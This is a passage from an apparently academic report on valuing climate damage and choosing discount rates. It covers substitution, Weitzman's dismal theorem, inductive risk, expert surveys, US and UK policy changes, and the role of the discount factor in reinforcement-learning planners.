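### Which losses count and what can replace them

Even a perfect estimate of lost output would miss some of the harm from warming. GDP measures production, so the death of a retired person hardly affects it and can even raise GDP per person. Rebuilding after a hurricane counts as output, and some studies find that disasters increase economic activity. Bottom-up studies can include deaths if someone sets a money value on a life, but Bilal and Stock note that these studies often omit biodiversity, crime and political instability. Research can show how warming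 affects each of these, but not whether an objective should count them.

A planner must also decide how far money can make up for what is lost. If a damage function expresses all harm as lost output, enough economic growth compensates for anything. Economists describe the alternative with a number σ, which measures how easily people can substitute goods for nature. Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner showed in 2007 that the value of nature relative to goods then grows each year at the rate

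(g − gₙ) / σ

where g is the growth of consumption and gₙ the growth of nature. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and nature stays the same. At σ = 2, the relative value of a forest grows by 1% a year and is 2.7 times as high after a century. At σ = 0.5, it grows by 4% a year and is about 50 times as high. With a discount rate of 4%, the second planner would give the loss of a forest in 2126 the same weight as its loss today.

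Part of σ, the elasticity of substitution between material goods and environmental ones, is factual, since surveys and prices show what people will trade for a clean river or a day in the woods. They provide much less evidence about what people in 2126 will want, and none about whether a forest has value apart from anyone's wants. In 2008, Sterner and Martin Persson added limited substitution to the DICE climate-economy model and argued that the Stern Review's call for strong action could be justified without its low discount rate.

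### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A single damage curve also leaves out the chance of far worse damage. In 2009, Weitzman published a "dismal theorem" about such chances. When people have little evidence about extreme outcomes, the probability they assign to those outcomes should fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Under the usual utility function, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value rises fast enough relative to the fall in probability, the expected value of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is infinite, and the planner should give up almost everything today to provide it.

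Suppose η = 2, and each tenfold deeper collapse is ten times less likely.

| Share of consumption left | Probability | Value of an extra unit | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each row adds more than the one before it, so the total has no limit. With η = 1, every row adds 0.1, and the total still has no limit. But if each deeper collapse were a thousand times less likely than the one before it, the rows would add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would stay below 1.2.

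Nordhaus replied that the infinite result requires both slowly shrinking probabilities and a value of consumption that rises without limit, and argued that neither is inevitable. Weitzman did not recommend infinite sacrifice either. He thought the sum needed a bound reflecting how much people value the survival of civilisation, and that the recommended policy could depend heavily on that bound. In the example, ordinary outcomes add about 1 to the total. A planner that ignores any collapse beyond the first row values the guaranteed unit at about 2, while one that includes all three rows values it at about 112. Regressions on past GDP cannot supply the bound, because the data include no collapse of civilisation.

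### How much evidence is enough

Bilal and Känzig's $149 estimate from local temperature is not statistically significant at the 5% level. A planner that counted only significant effects would treat it as zero. The 5% test limits how often researchers report an effect that doesn't exist, but not how often they miss a real one.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk. If missing a real harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 2 if the two mistakes are equally bad.

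Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave decisions to others. This is useful when one estimate serves many users, since a bank and a coastal town may need different thresholds for acting. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has still accepted the claim that the probability is 30%.

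Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such decisions also arise much earlier. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examining the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline cases before anyone could calculate a probability, and calling more of them tumours makes false positives more likely and false negatives less likely.

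Gregor Betz (2013), in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, replied that scientists can hedge at this stage too, by giving a range or saying only that a result is possible, until the remaining claim is beyond reasonable doubt. This is good advice for climate damage, and it would have discouraged people from treating 19% as a settled figure. But scientists must also judge how much to hedge. Kotz and colleagues published a range, and Schötz still considers the revised one too narrow. A range wide enough to cover every objection might no longer help anyone choose a policy.

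Someone may also have to choose a single path from a range of estimates. The 2024 NGFS scenarios use the median estimates of both warming and damage. Earlier scenarios used more pessimistic assumptions because the previous damage function was more likely to understate losses. A bank supervisor who cares most about avoiding a banking collapse might reasonably prefer the pessimistic path given the same evidence. On Betz's argument, scientists can avoid making this choice, but a planner's designers would still have to make it.

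Sometimes the decision is the same under all the disputed damage estimates. Bilal and Känzig put the average cost of cutting emissions at $80 a ton, so a planner acting for the whole world would approve the average cut whether the damage is $149 or $1,200 a ton. For the United States acting alone, the benefits to Americans exceed the cost only under the higher estimate. Jabusch, an investor, concludes from Curtin and Burgess that decision-makers should favour measures that are worthwhile whatever the damage turns out to be. That leaves out expensive measures whose main benefit is protection against severe damage. Uncertainty doesn't make zero a neutral estimate, though the US government has cited uncertainty as a reason to set climate damage aside.

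### Harm scores learned from data

An AI planner with a learned harm score would face some of the same problems. Its developers fit the score to a limited sample, a few odd cases may have a large influence, and the planner then applies the score to situations unlike any in the sample. Developers can adapt the check that exposed the Uzbek data by leaving out one group of raters or one source of examples, refitting the score and seeing whether the planner's choice changes. They must also decide how likely a harm has to be before the planner avoids it, and if they use a software default as the threshold, they settle Rudner's question without having considered it.

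Damage functions and scores trained on people's ratings differ in how they can be checked. Emmerling and colleagues could compare damage functions with what later happened to GDP, but a score trained on ratings can predict them perfectly even if the raters overlook a serious harm. Errors may also be more dangerous in a planner with many options. DICE makes only two decisions in each period, so it has few ways to exploit a mistake in its damage function. A planner that searches millions of possible actions is much more likely to find one that the score wrongly rates as harmless.

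## Surveys of experts, the public and published studies

A designer who doesn't want to choose δ and η without guidance can consult other people's recommendations. Researchers have surveyed economists, philosophers and the public about these choices and counted those made in published studies.

### What economists recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed economists in 2014 for *Discounting disentangled* (2018). They identified 627 potential experts, defined as anyone who had published on social discounting in a leading economics journal since 2000. Of these, 197 took part and 185 gave numerical answers. The survey asked respondents to imagine advising an international organisation that needed single, worldwide, long-term figures for judging public projects.

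| | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 0% | 2% | 2.27% | 10% |
| Pure time preference, δ | 0% | 0.5% | 1.10% | 8% |
| Inequality parameter, η | 0 | 1 | 1.35 | 5 |
| Growth per person, g | −2% | 1.6% | 1.70% | 5% |

The most common answer for δ was zero, and 38% of respondents gave 0.1% or less. That share is well short of the "broad consensus" for a rate at or near zero that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2014.

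Respondents agreed more on the overall discount rate. They also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and 77% gave a range that included 2%. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58%, and 31% accepted 4.5%, a long-term rate that Drupp and colleagues attribute to Nordhaus.

It is largely a coincidence that the median answers seem to fit the Ramsey rule (0.5% + 1 × 1.6% = 2.1%). When Drupp and colleagues applied the rule to each person's own δ, η and g, the median result was 3%, and only 36 people's results matched the rate they had recommended. Most respondents had therefore reached their rate in some other way. Some recommended a lower rate than the rule gives because growth is uncertain or because nature will become scarcer relative to other goods. Others recommended a higher one because public money could earn more elsewhere.

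Respondents also split 100% between justice towards later people and forecasts of market returns, and most gave some weight to both. Drupp and colleagues estimate that someone who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than someone who relied only on justice.

### The same rate from philosophers

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers who had written about discounting the same questions as economists. They found 46 such philosophers, of whom 29 replied. Only 15 gave numbers, and 11 gave an overall discount rate. The mean rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists', and the median was 2.4%.

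A University of Copenhagen press release, *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action, but stress ethical considerations* (2023), reports that 91% of philosophers are comfortable with a discount rate of 2%. That is 10 of the 11 who answered, or about a third of those who took part. A statistical test found no difference between the rates philosophers and economists gave, but with so few answers it could easily have missed a moderate one. Nesje and colleagues found the philosophers much more reluctant than the economists to reduce the problem to a few parameters, so those who gave a rate may not be typical.

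The philosophers who gave numbers had different reasons for them than the economists did. Nine of the 14 philosophers who answered on δ chose zero, compared with a quarter of the economists. On average, the philosophers gave justice 79% of the weight, against 62% among economists. Their median η was also higher, at 1.25, though this difference was not statistically significant. Under the Ramsey rule, their lower δ and higher η roughly cancel out. In an updated version of DICE, the philosophers' median values gave a social cost of carbon of $219 a ton for 2020, and the economists' gave $227.

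No philosopher held the median combination of δ = 0.075% and η = 1.25. Nesje and colleagues therefore also ran the model separately for each of the ten philosophers who had given both values, and took the median of the results. This gave $112 a ton, compared with $130 for the economists by the same method. Taking the median before running the model instead of afterwards nearly doubles the philosophers' figure, a far bigger effect than switching from one profession to the other.

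The agreement also depends on growth. The table applies each profession's median δ and η to the loss of 20 units in the century-long case.

| Growth per person | Value of the prevented loss, economists' medians | Value of the prevented loss, philosophers' medians |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.6% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 12.1 | 18.6 |
| −1% | 33 | 65 |

At the growth rate that the median economist expected, the two planners value the prevented loss almost equally. If growth stops, the philosophers' planner values it about 50% more than the economists' planner does, and if growth is very fast, it values it less. If η also set the planners' equity weights, a dollar lost by someone with a tenth of the reference income would count 10 times as much as a dollar lost at the reference income under the economists' median η, and nearly 18 times as much under the philosophers'.

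### Public concern for later generations

Law and Syropoulos (2026) report in *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* that concern for future generations is widespread in the United States, and more so than Americans think. They surveyed 1,000 adults online, in samples that roughly match the population (The Conversation, 2026). In one question, they listed the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and asked respondents how many belonged in their "moral circle" (*New study*, Good Good Good's reprint of the Conversation article).

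Answers to that question show whom respondents include, but not how much weight they give each person. Someone living 1,250 years from now gets 29% of full weight at δ = 0.1% and less than a hundred-millionth at δ = 1.5%. A respondent who included all 50 generations could consistently support either rate.

In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) found across five studies with 1,652 participants that people tended to give future generations moral standing, but less than they gave people alive today.

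In *Mapping and Increasing Americans’ Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) report eight studies of 6,464 Americans. They found support in both parties for institutions that represent and protect future people, but participants vastly underestimated this support among their peers. A designer who guesses at public opinion may well make the same mistake.

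Turning such attitudes into a value of δ is harder. *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting* (2026) finds that people's concern for future generations depends more on how they treat socially distant people than on how they treat delay. Suppose someone gives every stranger half the weight they give themselves, whenever the stranger lives. A researcher who attributed the lower weight entirely to time would calculate a δ of 0.7% a year from a question about strangers a century away, and 0.35% from one about strangers two centuries away. The respondent has no pure time preference, so a planner using either figure would wrongly favour today's strangers over later ones.

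*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) takes another approach, using international survey measures of patience and attitudes to risk in a model of carbon costs. The public data contain only a combined score for each, without the answers to the six underlying questions, so a modeller has to decide what yearly discount rate a given patience score represents. Like market interest rates, these scores reflect only how people treat their own future.

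### Public views on extra weight for the poor

*Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) surveyed 1,101 Dutch adults, asking them to choose between improving total health and reducing health inequality. The groups were anonymous in some questions and described by income in others. An online calculator based on the survey, the *Equity-Adjusted Net Health Benefit Tool* (2026), gives a median inequality aversion of 5.36. This number works like η, but for health instead of income. At that value, a health gain for a group with a health level of 62 counts 2.58 times as much as the same gain for a group at 74.

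People were much less inclined to favour the poor as such. About 52% gave health gains the same weight whatever the recipients' income, 31% gave more weight to gains for the poor and 18% gave more to gains for the rich.

This is not evidence against equity weights on money, because anyone who thinks, like Broome, that a healthy year is worth about the same to everyone could support such weights for lost income but not for health. A designer also cannot apply the health figure to income. With η = 5.36, a dollar lost by someone with a tenth of the reference income would count about 229,000 times as much as a dollar lost by someone with the reference income.

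*Public International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (2025) describes survey experiments by Fabre and colleagues in the United States and four Western European countries on a global climate scheme that would cost those countries money. Six in ten respondents preferred a political programme that included the scheme. A test that hides individual answers found no sign that people exaggerated their support to look good.

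*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that the income weights the US budget office adopted under President Biden may reflect that office's values but not society's. Support for a climate scheme does not answer this objection, because almost any η above zero would favour some transfer to poorer countries. To estimate η, researchers would need to ask how much of the money people would accept losing in the transfer, as in Greaves's leaky-bucket case.

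### What 515 studies report

Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon. About 60% of studies from the 2000s showed results for several discount rates. More than half of those from 2015 to 2025 used only one rate, although the paper's introduction gives this share as "nearly half". The use of equity weights fell from almost 40% of studies in 2000–2005 to under 5% in 2020–2025.

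A study that uses a single discount rate may still state it openly, and a study that tests a new damage function has a reason to hold the rate fixed. But readers who prefer another rate usually can't convert the result themselves, because they would need to know when the damage occurs. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% makes a loss 50 years away count 1.6 times as much and a loss 150 years away count 4.3 times as much.

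The use of equity weights has declined, and hardly any recent study applies them, even though the median η of 1 that economists recommend implies substantial weights. Drupp and colleagues suspect that the economists they surveyed thought of η mainly in connection with differences over time. If so, neither the survey nor current practice shows that economists have considered equity weights and rejected them.

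### Whether a median has authority

For factual inputs such as growth, the median of many forecasts may well be more accurate than one person's guess. A median δ isn't more accurate in this sense, but it helps a designer see whether a choice of δ is unusual and how many specialists would object.

The median also depends on whom the researchers ask. In the economists' survey, 167 of the quantitative responses came from men and 16 from women, and only 14 came from outside Europe and the Americas. Economists in Europe recommended an average discount rate of 1.9%, compared with 2.6% for those elsewhere. Selecting experts by their publications in leading journals may have left out people from developing countries, where Bressler expects most deaths from warming.

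Drupp and colleagues defend consulting specialists on the grounds that they have spent more time than the public on a complicated subject. That is a good reason to ask them whether a set of values is consistent, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much other people's wellbeing counts. Nesje and colleagues surveyed philosophers because they are trained in ethics, but the median of the philosophers' answers leaves out the arguments behind them.

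A survey of the general public would avoid relying on the views of one profession, and some of the economists wanted more public participation. But it would reach only people alive now, and their agreement is weak grounds for imposing a loss on people born in 2120. Since somebody alive now has to choose, though, a broad survey is a better basis for the choice than one designer's preference.

### Copying the standard 2%

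The economists recommended the 2% rate for discounting sums of money. If a planner's reward is the utility of consumption, as in RICE-N, the utility function has already reduced the value of gains to richer people. A designer who also discounts that reward at 2% a year (γ = 0.98 with yearly steps) counts growth twice. With η = 1 and growth of 1.6% a year, the planner in effect discounts consumption at about 3.6%. The present value of the prevented loss in the century-long case then falls from 2.8 units to 0.6, so the planner no longer spends the 1 unit needed to prevent it.

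The survey figure to use for such a planner would be δ, the rate of pure time preference, on which the experts disagreed a good deal. Their median of 0.5% a year gives a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.995. A 2% discount rate is also a problem if the reward counts lives saved, because a death in a century then counts only 14% as much as one today.

The survey question also concerned "certainty-equivalent" amounts, meaning guaranteed sums that are as good or as bad as an uncertain outcome. A planner that averages the possible money losses without this adjustment will give too little weight to losses that come when people are already poor.

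A fixed 2% discount rate also builds in the growth forecasts that economists made in 2014. With the median δ and η, the Ramsey rate would be 0.5% if growth stopped and 4.6% if growth reached 4.1%. Copying δ and η separately lets the rate follow growth, but the designer must then defend both values and decide whether η should also apply to inequality among living people.

A single rate can also remove distinctions that respondents thought essential. One philosopher set δ at 0% for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate damage, and at 3% for everything else.

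## How governments set, hid and reversed these numbers

An official writing a rule on car exhaust has to use some figure, even if experts still disagree about δ and η. In the United States, the official social cost of carbon has changed every time the White House has changed parties since 2009.

### From $42 a ton to under $5 to $190

Many of the settings go back to Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 instructions on how agencies should add up costs and benefits. The office told agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7% and to consider effects on the United States, not the world, according to *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, a history by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The 7% rate represents what private investment earns, and the 3% rate represents what consumers ask in return for waiting.

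The Obama administration's interagency working group departed from the circular on both points. It counted damage worldwide, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is released. It also used a 3% discount rate for its main estimate and left out the 7% rate. The result was $42 a ton, according to Friedman, a *New York Times* reporter.

The first Trump administration cut the figure to less than $5. It kept the same climate-economy models but counted only damage inside the United States and returned to discount rates of 3% and 7%. If a tenth of the world's damage falls on the United States, counting only domestic damage is enough to reduce $42 to about $4. This is a value choice about people, because it gives no weight to losses in other countries. A designer who used the $5 figure as "the cost of carbon" in a planner would build in the same choice.

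Citizens also suffer from other countries' emissions, which weakens the defense that a government should count only domestic damage because it answers to its own citizens. If ten equal countries each bore a tenth of the damage and counted only their own share, none would pay more than $4.20 to avoid a ton of emissions that costs them $42 in total.

The Biden administration went back to counting damage worldwide. A federal court in Louisiana blocked its figures, but an appeals court allowed their use again in 2022. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a new estimate of $190, using a discount rate that starts at 2%. It also gave estimates of $120 for a rate of 2.5% and $340 for 1.5%. Inflation accounts for about $9 of the rise from $42, and the rest comes from the lower rate and from newer projections, climate modelling and damage estimates.

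### Separate modules and a rate fitted to bond yields

In January 2017, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, had proposed a way to make such updates routine. The working group had been running three complete models and combining their results, so a reader who disagreed with one part could not easily replace it. The academies recommended four separate modules that specialists in each field could revise. These would cover population and the economy, the climate, damage, and discounting. The academies also recommended that the government update the whole estimate about every five years, with public comment and outside review. President Trump disbanded the working group two months later, but the EPA used the four-module design for its 2023 estimate.

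A separate discounting module makes the rate easy to find, but someone still has to choose it. Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, criticise how the EPA chose it in its draft. The agency fitted a simple model of one representative consumer to the yields on ten-year Treasury bonds and extended the model hundreds of years into the future. Heal and colleagues object that infinitely many consumer models fit the same prices, and that this one performs poorly on riskier assets. People may also be more impatient about the next ten years than about the distant future, in which case the method makes the long-run rate too high.

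The procedure produces values for δ and η that look like measurements. Heal and colleagues sympathise with the agency, because federal officials expect close scrutiny and lawsuits, and bond data are easier to defend than a statement about how much people in 2200 matter. The agency's caution did little to protect the estimate.

### The memo of May 2025

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and signed an order disbanding the working group that Biden had revived and withdrawing its documents. On 5 May, the budget office's acting head of regulatory affairs issued a memo, Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. The memo ended the government's uniform estimate and directed agencies to consider emissions only where the law plainly requires it. Agencies that must count tons of emissions because of a court ruling "should not monetize" them. Clark expects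 the cases that need a money value to be "few to none". In those cases, agencies must follow the 2003 circular and, as a rule, count only domestic effects.

The memo's reason is that the uncertainties are "too great". Clark argues that highly uncertain dollar figures would mislead the public if shown beside costs that agencies can measure with more certainty. The uncertainties listed include economic growth, population, new technology, "what appropriate discount rates to use" and whether emissions are changing the climate at all.

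Growth and population are uncertain facts, but the discount rate is partly a value choice. Disagreement about the rate is not enough to rule out a money value, because the same objection would apply to the distant benefits of a dam or a bridge. The government still tells agencies to value those benefits, using discount rates of 3% and 7%.

Leaving emissions out of the sum can have the same effect as valuing them at zero. Suppose a rule costs industry $100 million, produces $70 million in other health benefits and avoids a million tons of carbon dioxide. Its costs exceed its counted benefits by $30 million whether the carbon dioxide is left out or valued at zero.

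| Official value of a ton | Value of avoided emissions | Net benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $42 (Obama) | $42 million | $12 million |
| $5 (first Trump term, upper limit) | $5 million | −$25 million |
| $190 (Biden) | $190 million | $160 million |
| No money value (2025 memo) | Not counted | −$30 million |

A planner that always used the current official value would approve the rule, reject it, approve it and reject it again. If an agency leaves out the value of avoided emissions, it can still describe them in words, and an official who is willing to can approve the rule despite a negative total. Leaving out the value therefore does not always have the same effect as setting it to zero.

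The worry about false precision is reasonable, and the 2003 circular already offers a remedy, break-even analysis. When a benefit is hard to price, the analyst calculates how much it would have to be worth for the rule's benefits to cover its costs. Here the break-even value is $30 a ton, well below Rennert and colleagues' average of $80 at a 3% discount rate. Michael Greenstone, an economist who worked on the original estimate, told Friedman that policies can assume climate change has no impacts, "but that does not make it so".

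### Repealing the endangerment finding

On 12 February 2026 the EPA removed much of the legal basis for the rules in which agencies had used a carbon cost. It repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding", which said that greenhouse gases endanger the health and welfare of "current and future generations", together with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The finding had obliged the agency to regulate these gases, after the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that they count as pollutants.

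The EPA's main legal arguments for the repeal were that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress never clearly authorised rules of this importance (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*). The agency also called regulating vehicles "futile", because ending all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error. It did not base the repeal on a new estimate of damage.

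The futility argument contains a choice about how to measure harm. A planner that ignores every effect too small to detect will dismiss one source of emissions after another, although together they cause the warming. The social cost of carbon avoids this by valuing each tonne's small share of the damage. Tandon and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that Biden's vehicle standards and related policies would have avoided nearly 8 billion tonnes of emissions over three decades. Avoiding those emissions would be worth about $1.5 trillion at a flat $190 per tonne, but only about $40 billion at $5.

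Opponents went to the federal appeals court in Washington as soon as the repeal was published on 18 February, and a group of 24 states followed in March. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Part of the dispute concerns public comment. The draft relied on a report by five researchers who reject the scientific consensus, but the final version dropped it and added an analysis of futility. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, states and environmental groups asked the EPA in April to reconsider because it had carried out technical analyses after the comment period closed. In June, environmental and health groups filed a separate lawsuit over the agency's procedures (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

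In late July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the main case while the EPA redid its analysis. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, quotes their motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* and calls it a delaying tactic. By mid-August, six months after the first filing, the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a website that opposes climate regulation.

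### COBRA's default discount rate

Federal, state and local officials use the EPA's COBRA software to estimate the health and economic benefits of cleaner air. In 2025 its default discount rate was 2%, from a 2023 revision of Circular A-4. On 30 September 2025 the agency edited the program's question-and-answer page to tell users to enter 7% and 3% by hand. It also removed the link to the document behind the 2% rate. EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites, reported this in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The software still defaulted to 2% when EDGI wrote.

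A health benefit that arrives in 20 years keeps 67% of its value at a discount rate of 2%, 55% at 3% and 26% at 7%. Someone who opened the program and left its default in place used 2%, while someone who had read the web page used 3% and 7%. Neither had to think about how much people in the future should count, and the same is true of a programmer who accepts the default discount factor in Stable-Baselines3, γ = 0.99.

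The 2% rate was also a value choice, and a default of 7% would pass on a different one. However, EDGI points out that the Biden administration sought expert peer review and public comment before adopting 2%, whereas the Trump administration restored the 2003 circular by executive order and, nearly ten months later, had sought neither.

### Britain's review of its discount rate

British departments must follow the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging spending proposals. Its main discount rate was 3.5% from 2003 until 2026. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) break this rate down into the terms of the Ramsey rule plus one percentage point for catastrophic risk. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, the rate falls after year 30 to 3% until year 75 and then to 2.5% until year 125.

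The declining schedule is just enough to change the decision in the century-long case. At a constant 3.5%, preventing the loss of 20 units is worth 0.6 units today, less than the 1 unit it takes, but under the schedule it is worth 1.02 units.

The Treasury ordered a review after complaints that the discount rate "unfairly undermines" projects whose benefits arrive late, as Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* reports. The HM Treasury terms of reference gave the two economists conducting the review full control over what they wrote, but allowed the Treasury to reject their advice. The economists surveyed interested groups, consulted academic experts and published their recommendations in June 2026.

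| Component | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Inequality parameter, η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth per person, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Rounding up in light of other evidence | None | 0.125% |
| Allowance for risk | 1% | 1% |
| **Discount rate** | **3.5%** | **3%** |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999. Correcting it alone would have lowered the rate to 3%, but the higher η nearly cancels that reduction, since 1.25 × 1.5% is 1.875%. In the recommended formula, the half-point cut is therefore effectively the new disaster adjustment, which reflects the extra value of guaranteed benefits if society becomes much poorer.

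The allowance for risk stays at 1%, but its meaning changes. It used to cover human extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom now justify it on the grounds that most projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well. Their welfare model supports an allowance of 0.5% and their market data 1.9%, so the 1% is a judgement between the two. Projects that bring benefits mainly in a disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic, would have a discount rate of 1.5%. With the later reductions they propose, the prevented loss in the century-long case is worth 1.6 units for an ordinary project and 6.8 for one that helps mainly in a disaster.

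The review also found that the Green Book used an η of 1 for differences over time and 1.3 for differences between people alive now. The review recommends 1.25 for both, which would make a given gain count 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. Departments already have such weights but use them inconsistently.

Freeman and Groom also recommend that officials stop testing very long projects with δ at zero as well as 0.5%, which is less welcome for anyone who wants to see the value choices. Setting δ to zero makes a benefit a century away worth about 1.6 times as much. Freeman and Groom want the guidance to give one unequivocal rate, and they would have officials show the undiscounted costs and benefits over time instead of running the test. That could be more useful than the test if departments publish the figures, because a reader who knows when the benefits arrive can apply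 any rate.

The government announced the cut to 3% in September, saying it wanted transport, housing and social projects to get a "fairer hearing", Parashuraman reported for Reuters. It then accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised a review every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) collects the findings, the technical annexes and the government's reply on one web page.

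### Germany's two carbon costs

Germany's Environment Agency applies equity weights and publishes its results for two values of δ. Its 2020 guidance put the cost of a ton of CO2 emitted that year at €195 with δ at 1% and €680 with δ at zero. Officials can see how much δ changes the cost, and they have to choose which figure to use. The effect of the equity weights is harder to see because both figures include them.

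The agency's figures are recommendations. For federal investment and purchasing, the German climate law sets a minimum carbon price equal to the price in the national trading scheme for fuel emissions, which was €55 in 2025. A department can therefore comply while using a price far below either of the agency's estimates.

### Openness, consultation and durability

Openness helped people criticise and repair these numbers, but it did not make them last. Freeman and Groom could say which part of Britain's 3.5% was out of date because the Treasury had published the parts. The EPA documented its $190 in detail and put it through peer review and public comment, but the government abandoned it within a year and a half. Britain's 3.5% lasted 23 years, through two changes of the party in power, partly because nobody updated the growth figure in it.

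The legal form of a decision seems to matter more for its survival. A president can withdraw guidance that an earlier president issued, even if the public commented on it. The endangerment finding was a formal rule, so the EPA had to publish a draft repeal, invite comments and defend the repeal in court. The EPA still repealed the finding, at least for now, but these requirements slowed the reversal and gave opponents grounds to challenge it.

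Such numbers do not always change with elections. The British rate applies to roads and hospitals as well as the environment, so it is less tied to any single political dispute than a carbon price is. A closer American comparison is Circular A-4, which applies to every kind of regulation. Its 3% and 7% rates lasted from 2003 to 2023, under four presidents, until they too became part of the dispute over climate policy.

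Politics played a part in the British process. The Treasury called the review because people disliked the old rate's effect on their projects, and ministers announced the lower rate as part of a plan to increase investment. But the authors had to justify each part of the number, and the government replied to them in public. The American memo of 2025 listed the discount rate as one of its uncertainties but gave no appropriate rate for climate damage and no reason for choosing one.

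## Experiments with reinforcement-learning planners

British officials could correct the outdated growth figure in their discount rate because the Treasury had published that figure separately. A reinforcement-learning planner usually has just one number for time, the discount factor γ, which serves several purposes. A designer who adjusts γ to make training work also changes how much later outcomes count.

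### The four jobs of γ

One purpose of the discount factor γ is to keep total reward finite. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the total is infinite, which is the problem Koopmans raised about δ. As with δ, any discounting, however small, solves it.

γ also steadies learning. Many systems keep an estimate of how good each situation is, and at every step they move that estimate towards

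reward now + γ × estimated value of the next situation

Errors in the value estimates for later situations pass back to earlier ones, and the discount factor γ shrinks them at each step. At γ = 0.99, an error takes about 460 steps to shrink to a hundredth of its size, and at 0.999 it takes about 4,600. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) note in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that researchers have come to treat γ as another training setting.

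A low γ can help when data are scarce. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) generated 1,000 random problems on a four-by-four grid, let an algorithm learn from a limited number of 50-step walks, and compared its estimates with the true values at γ = 0.99. When there were few walks to learn from, the estimates were more accurate if the algorithm used a γ below 0.99. They also prove that, for a standard learning method, lowering γ has the same effect, after some rescaling, as leaving it unchanged and penalising large value estimates.

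In the small grids, a conventional penalty of this kind helped about as much as lowering γ. A designer may therefore be able to use such a penalty to make learning steadier and set γ on ethical grounds. With larger function approximators, such as neural networks, the two methods did not always perform equally well.

γ can also stand for risk. Drawing on a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou, Fedus and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the process continues for another step. With yearly steps, γ = 0.99 then means a 1% chance each year that everything ends, ten times the allowance for extinction in the Stern Review. A constant γ fits only if the planner knows the risk exactly. If the risk averages 1% a year but is uncertain in the way Sozou assumed, a reward keeps 50% of its weight after a century, compared with 37% for a known risk, and 25% after three centuries, compared with 5%. As in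 Weitzman's average, the distant future counts mainly in the cases where the rate turns out to be low. Tarsney's objection to a fixed allowance for extinction applies here as well, because a planner that can affect the risk needs to have it in its forecasts.

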